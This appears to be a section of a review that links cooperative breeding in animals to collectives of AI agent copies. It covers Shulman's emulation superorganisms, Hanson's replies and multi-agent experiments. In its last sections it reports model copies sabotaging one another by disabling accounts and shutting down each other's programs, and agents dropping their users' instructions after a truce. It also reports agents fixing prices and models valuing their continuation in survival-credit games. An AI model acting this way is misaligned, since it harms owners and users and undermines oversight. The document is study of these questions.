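*Damaraland mole-rats do not rely on helpers for reproduction or survival* (2023), a field study by Jack Thorley and colleagues in the Kalahari, has since raised doubts about how much helpers contribute. Females usually left home and settled alone in new burrows, where they survived well and stayed in good condition, often for several years, until a male arrived. Pairs that the researchers put together bred about as successfully as larger established groups. Larger groups raised slightly more pups, but adults in them did not live longer.

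This is strong evidence against the claim that these mole-rats need a group to find enough food. Helpers still make some difference. In 2020, Thomas Houslay and colleagues found that breeding females in captive colonies worked less and were more fertile when they had more helpers. But captive animals do not have to search for scattered tubers, and in the wild helpers had a small effect on the number of pups.

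If b is small, helping can satisfy Hamilton's rule only if c is smaller still. Such a small c is plausible for a young mole-rat with no mate, especially when the soil is too hard to dig through to leave. Ecology may then mainly delay departure rather than make helpers very productive. Naked mole-rats live in much larger colonies, so the Kalahari results may not apply to them.

### Resource defence and collective action

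The ecological benefits in these three groups are of more than one kind. Shen and Rubenstein (2025), in *Climate, cooperation and social evolution*, divide the advantages of group life into two types. Resource defence benefits come from access to something valuable that the group controls but does not significantly increase, such as a safe territory that a member might inherit. Collective action benefits come from what members can achieve only by cooperating, such as finding more food or driving off predators.

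They developed this "dual benefits framework" mainly for birds and mammals, to explain why cooperative breeding is common in both stable and harsh environments. Cooperative hornbills, for example, live mostly in stable places, while cooperative starlings tend to live where rainfall varies greatly. In stable places good territories fill up, and a newcomer takes a share of a fixed resource, so residents have more reason to tolerate relatives than strangers. In unpredictable places an extra member, related or not, may help everyone get through a bad year. The framework therefore predicts mostly family groups in stable environments and groups that can include non-relatives in fluctuating ones.

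A group can form only if its members together produce more young than they would have separately. If a group of ten Damaraland mole-rats raises hardly more pups than a pair, living together is worthwhile only if the other eight would have raised very few elsewhere.

Eusocial shrimp fit the prediction for stable places, since a sponge is a lasting resource and the colonies are families. But communal shrimp also live in sponges, often with non-relatives. Dampwood termites also have a valuable home, yet their colonies merge with unrelated ones. Mole-rats in the Kalahari face unpredictable rain but live mostly in families. The framework describes tendencies, so it allows for some of these cases, but the type of benefit alone would not have been enough to predict which species had workers.

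The two types of benefit can also be hard to tell apart. A shrimp colony that drives away intruders is both defending a resource and acting collectively. To test the framework on eusociality, researchers would have to classify the benefits available to each species without looking at its social system, and include related species that live alone or in pairs.

Termites may be the best group for such a test. Members of wood-dwelling species seem to stay at home mainly for the resource, and most can still breed. Foraging species depend more on collective action, and many have workers that cannot breed. If this association holds across the independent origins of true workers, the type of benefit would help explain why some helpers became permanently sterile, even if it does not explain why their ancestors first stayed at home.

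## Collectives of AI copies

Copies of one AI system are as alike as aphids in a clone. Most clonal aphids have no soldiers, so likeness alone is a poor reason to expect a group of copies to act as one. Carl Shulman (2010) thought that copied minds would have other reasons to do so. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* discusses emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. His definition depends only on this willingness, whereas Wheeler's definition for insects depends on permanent castes.

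### What copied minds could gain from accepting deletion

Shulman started from the benefit of cooperation, because larger benefits mean stronger selection. He thought the benefits would be extremely high for emulations that did not object to being deleted.

People work much better at some times than at others. An owner could save an emulation at its most productive, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards to free the computer for the next one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer tasks, the owner could save a new version once the emulation had learned what the job required.

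Deletion would also let a lineage experiment. Thousands or millions of copies could try different training or software changes, and the best copies would become the template for the next generation. Most software changes would probably do harm, so a lineage could explore them only if it could delete the failures. Some improvements might work only for the lineage that discovered them, which would increase its lead over time.

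The last advantage is trust. An owner could test a saved emulation's loyalties exhaustively, and every new copy would start with the same loyalties. If each copy accepted deletion after a short time, its values could not drift far. Such copies could cooperate even where no law enforced their agreements.

The members could have different motives. Some might share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity matters and personal identity does not. For them, deletion in favour of a copy saved the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other. If A creates B and C and values them equally, A does best if each of them values the other as much as itself. A mother insect has a similar interest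 in cooperation among her young.

### How selection might favour superorganisms

Shulman expected owners to keep copying skilled emulations until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. At that point, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computing power, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A superorganism could also limit how many copies it made of an improved worker, which would keep its profits high enough to pay for more experiments without relying on patents or copyright to stop piracy.

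A country could ban such practices, but it might then fall behind countries that allowed them. Shulman also imagined two powers, each of which could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For individuals who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost copies, so it would be more willing to attack.

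Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a "singleton", a form of global governance strong enough to control competition, prevented it. But superorganisms could also help create a singleton, because copies with known loyalties could staff its police or inspect rival powers for treaty violations. He thought this would increase the danger of a permanent world government with bad values and reduce the danger of unlimited competition. He recommended selecting and testing the earliest emulations carefully, since their character might persist.

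### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman had used, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson observed that both species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. Members of a team share more values than members of a nation do. Coordination also depends on more than shared values, so agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources.

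He also thought that relying on short-lived copies of one emulation would slow innovation. Copies that spend a long time on different jobs learn different things and may be hard to merge into one mind. The emulation that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

Above all, Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains with little effort. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies would take little extra work. He accepted that workers copied from one highly trained emulation could coordinate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

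Hanson's objections are strongest against the predicted scale. Shulman showed why a lineage that accepts deletion might outcompete one that does not, but this does not mean a billion copies would stay united. The objection about merging minds is weaker for today's AI agents, which can write down what they learn for other agents to read. Both men were also writing about minds that start with a human fear of death, which software trained differently may not have.

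### Why shared weights are not relatedness

Today's AI agents are not emulations. Most run on large language models, whose responses depend on their weights, the numbers set during training. Copies of a model have identical weights, but this may not justify putting r = 1 into Hamilton's rule and expecting them to help each other whenever b exceeds c. The objections below are inferences from the biology in earlier sections, not findings about AI.

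Unlike an animal, an AI agent that receives help has no extra offspring that might carry the helper's genes. Developers decide which weights to keep, and customers decide how many copies to run. When one agent stops working, the developer can start another copy from the same weights. In Hamilton's terms, the cost of self-sacrifice is therefore close to zero, and so is the benefit unless someone responds to the result by running more copies.

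Relatedness also depends on the population. Suppose a fraction p of all agents run a certain model, and such an agent's partner runs the same model with probability f. Relatedness for whatever in the weights makes that model helpful is then

r = (f − p)/(1 − p)

If 60% of agents run the model and partners meet at random, the fraction of the model's partners that are copies (f) is also 0.6, and relatedness (r) is zero, even though most partners are exact copies. If f is instead 0.9, with the model's share still at 60%, r is 0.75. If every agent runs the same model, r is undefined, because there is no alternative model for selection to favour or eliminate.

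Finally, copies can have different instructions, rewards and owners. Copies with different roles still fit the analogy, since queens and workers can develop from the same genes. Different aims are a more serious problem, because an agent that helps a rival company's copy may not advance any goal in its own instructions.

### When a colony counts as one individual

A theory of insect colonies helps to identify when selection could shape a team of agents as a unit. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, modelled colonies that each have one queen and a fixed number of sterile workers. Only queens reproduce, so the change in a gene's average frequency due to selection is

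Cov(w, p)

Here w is a colony's expected reproductive success and p is the queen's genetic value, which measures how much of the gene she carries. The covariance is positive if queens with more of the gene tend to have more successful colonies.

Twyman and Gardner then treated each colony as an agent that tries to maximise its reproductive success, and asked whether this description matches how selection acts. They checked six correspondences. For example, if every colony already reproduces as successfully as possible, selection should change nothing and no rare variant should be able to spread. If colonies differ in success, genes associated with the more successful ones should become more common.

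All six correspondences hold when the queen's genes control the colony's traits. They also hold when workers' genes have some or all of the control, but one of them is then empty unless the queen is related to the workers, though even very low relatedness is enough. This is because sterile workers cannot pass on a gene that improves the colony, so it can spread only if the queen carries it too. If workers can reproduce or there are several queens, selection also acts within the colony and all six fail.

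The last column of the table is an inference that treats a developer's decision to keep a model or train it further as the counterpart of reproduction.

| Insect colony | Does it count as one adaptive individual? | Closest case among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The queen's genes control everything | Yes, whatever the relatedness | One model runs every agent, and the developer keeps it if the team does well |
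| Workers' genes matter and the queen is related to them | Yes | The lead and the helpers run different models, and the team's success counts in favour of both |
| Workers' genes matter and the queen is unrelated to them | Only trivially, because selection cannot improve what workers contribute | The helpers' model gets no credit for the team's success |
| Workers also reproduce | No | Training rewards each agent for its own score, even at its teammates' expense |

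Twyman and Gardner included the first case to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic for insects. This case matches the 2010 description of workers as "robots", which fits AI agents better than insects because an agent does not normally decide whether its weights are copied. Based on the table, how developers assign rewards also seems to matter more than whether agents share the same weights. For example, two copies trained to beat each other would be under something like selection within the colony.

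The theory begins with colonies that already have sterile workers, so it does not explain how eusociality starts. For AI, it likewise indicates when repeated selection could improve a team as a whole, but not whether a group of copies would begin to act as a unit. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) write that once groups become units, they tend to shape their members' incentives to favor cooperation, and the members tend to become simpler over time. In their view, the group faces a trade-off, because intelligent members are more useful but simple ones are easier to control.

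### The benefits of working as a team

An ecological explanation starts with what agents can achieve together. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring this as a "collaboration gain":

Γ = team's performance / best performance of a single agent with the same budget

If Γ is above 1, the team gains from collaboration, not just from using more computing power. Using Γ is similar to counting only the extra siblings a helper adds, not the whole brood.

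Many teams do not reach that threshold. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent under matched conditions on ten sets of tasks. At most one did better, and the other five scored 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points lower. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so newer models may gain more from teamwork, but the result still shows that grouping has drawbacks as well as benefits.

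Some of the benefit can come from specialising. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (units of text a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's finds were outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The team's main advantage may therefore have been its freedom to choose where to look.

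A shared workspace can also lead agents to form a group without a plan. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, cite an incident in which about 700 of 1,200 independently launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, taking on roles and tasks that nobody had designed.

### A team of 1,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's technical report, people sometimes commented on priorities or encouraged the AI agents, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how a larger team of agents then reproduced the proof with less guidance.

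| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens | About a third as many |
| Coordination | A platform built for formal mathematics, with direction from a researcher | General-purpose tools, one lead agent and 999 helpers |

All 1,000 agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. They had 60 statements to prove. Each agent wrote proofs on its own branch of a shared code repository and submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The lead divided up the problem and assigned the parts, and the software sent it 19 reminders of the time left.

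Identical weights were not enough to keep such a team working together. In early attempts at the first proof, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Martin and colleagues report that moving to the specialised platform solved this. The platform kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones needed to prove it, so any agent could see which statements were ready to work on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that this helped to compensate for the agents' deteriorating memory. The early agents already shared a goal and ran on Claude models, so the shared graph most likely explains the improvement.

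The record works somewhat like life insurance in wasps, because other agents can build on a proof after the agent that wrote it has stopped. It also resembles a valuable nest, since an agent working alone would have to start again with far less. Both parallels are inferences, and they don't extend to the decision to stay, because a young wasp can leave but these agents could connect only to the team's own systems and to the model. The benefits of teamwork therefore explain why Anthropic built the team, but they don't explain why the agents stayed in it.

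The second run was not a controlled test of either factor, because it started with 47 results from the first proof, used a newer model, and had no team of mixed models or single agent with the same budget for comparison. Copies with shared tools also do not always coordinate well. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 copies build a computer game together. Groups running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. The agents in each group had identical weights, so something else must explain the differences between groups, probably the models' skill at working with others.

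### Do models favour their own copies?

Models sometimes treat copies of themselves differently from other agents, but the effect depends heavily on wording. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three models in a simulation where each agent had to earn credits to keep running. GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for its "continuation", a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued credits for other agents less. It often accepted shutdown to gain credits for a continuation but almost never for a fork, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. GLM 5.3 behaved broadly like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all agents as well as itself, and favoured copies only when told that its score would be an average over many runs. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used an investment game, in which most models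 that believed they were playing against themselves contributed slightly less under cooperative instructions and slightly more under selfish ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that most of 16 models cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less. Visible labels can matter more than the weights. When Del Giudice and colleagues labelled teammates by model family, the group split along those labels, even when they were false or were only colours.

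### Rival predictions

If AI agents cooperate mainly because they share weights, copies should cooperate no matter who owns them. If common goals and a shared store of work matter more, having the same owner and task should predict cooperation better than being the same model. The predictions in the table are inferences from these two views.

| Agents | If shared weights matter most | If common goals and shared work matter most |
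|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model with rival owners | Help each other, even at their owners' expense | Compete, unless they can agree on rules |
| Different models with one goal and one store of work | Favour copies of themselves and work poorly as a team | Act as one team |
| Copies with one goal but no shared record | Act as one team | Duplicate work and lose track of it |

The early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem fit the right-hand column of the last row. The closest evidence for the first row is an experiment in which Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first. In all the models tested, they soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6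 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. Identical weights did not prevent conflict, though the copies may not have realised that the others were copies of the same model.

Some Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. This fits Hanson's argument that agreed rules can replace shared values. It also shows a risk to owners, since agents that make peace with each other may stop doing what they were told. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents told to maximise their own profits began fixing prices almost immediately. Higher prices benefited each agent individually, so the price fixing need not reflect loyalty among copies.

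The best evidence for the second row comes from Del Giudice and colleagues' study of mixed-model groups. Their games had a common goal, such as agreeing on a leader, but no lasting store of work. Without labels, the groups did not split by model and succeeded 96% of the time, but success fell to 81% when labels were added. Different weights were therefore not a great obstacle until labels identified the agents.

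The kind of shared resource probably matters too. A library of proofs grows as agents add to it, whereas a fixed budget shrinks as they use it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for different users but shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order, in 77 scenarios across four environments. In all four, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. Conflicting loyalties may not be the only cause, because a single agent also doesn't need to pass information to other agents.

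These studies used different tasks and models, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. A better test would use one task and vary the weights, the goals and the shared record separately. It should include cases where all three are favourable, since the factors may multiply, as r and b do in Hamilton's rule. For example, a shared record is of little use to agents with opposite goals, and agents with a common goal achieve little if they cannot see each other's work.

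Cases in which agents appear to sacrifice themselves are the hardest to explain. Perrault and Wilder discuss OpenAI training runs in which models cooperated in ways that often reduced an individual agent's chance of success. The agents may have valued the group for its own sake, or expected similar agents to advance their own goals. Being near-duplicates may also simply have made coordination easier. To separate the first two explanations, Perrault and Wilder suggest giving a copy a reward opposed to the agent's own. An agent that values its group should keep helping the copy, while one that helps because their goals agree should stop.
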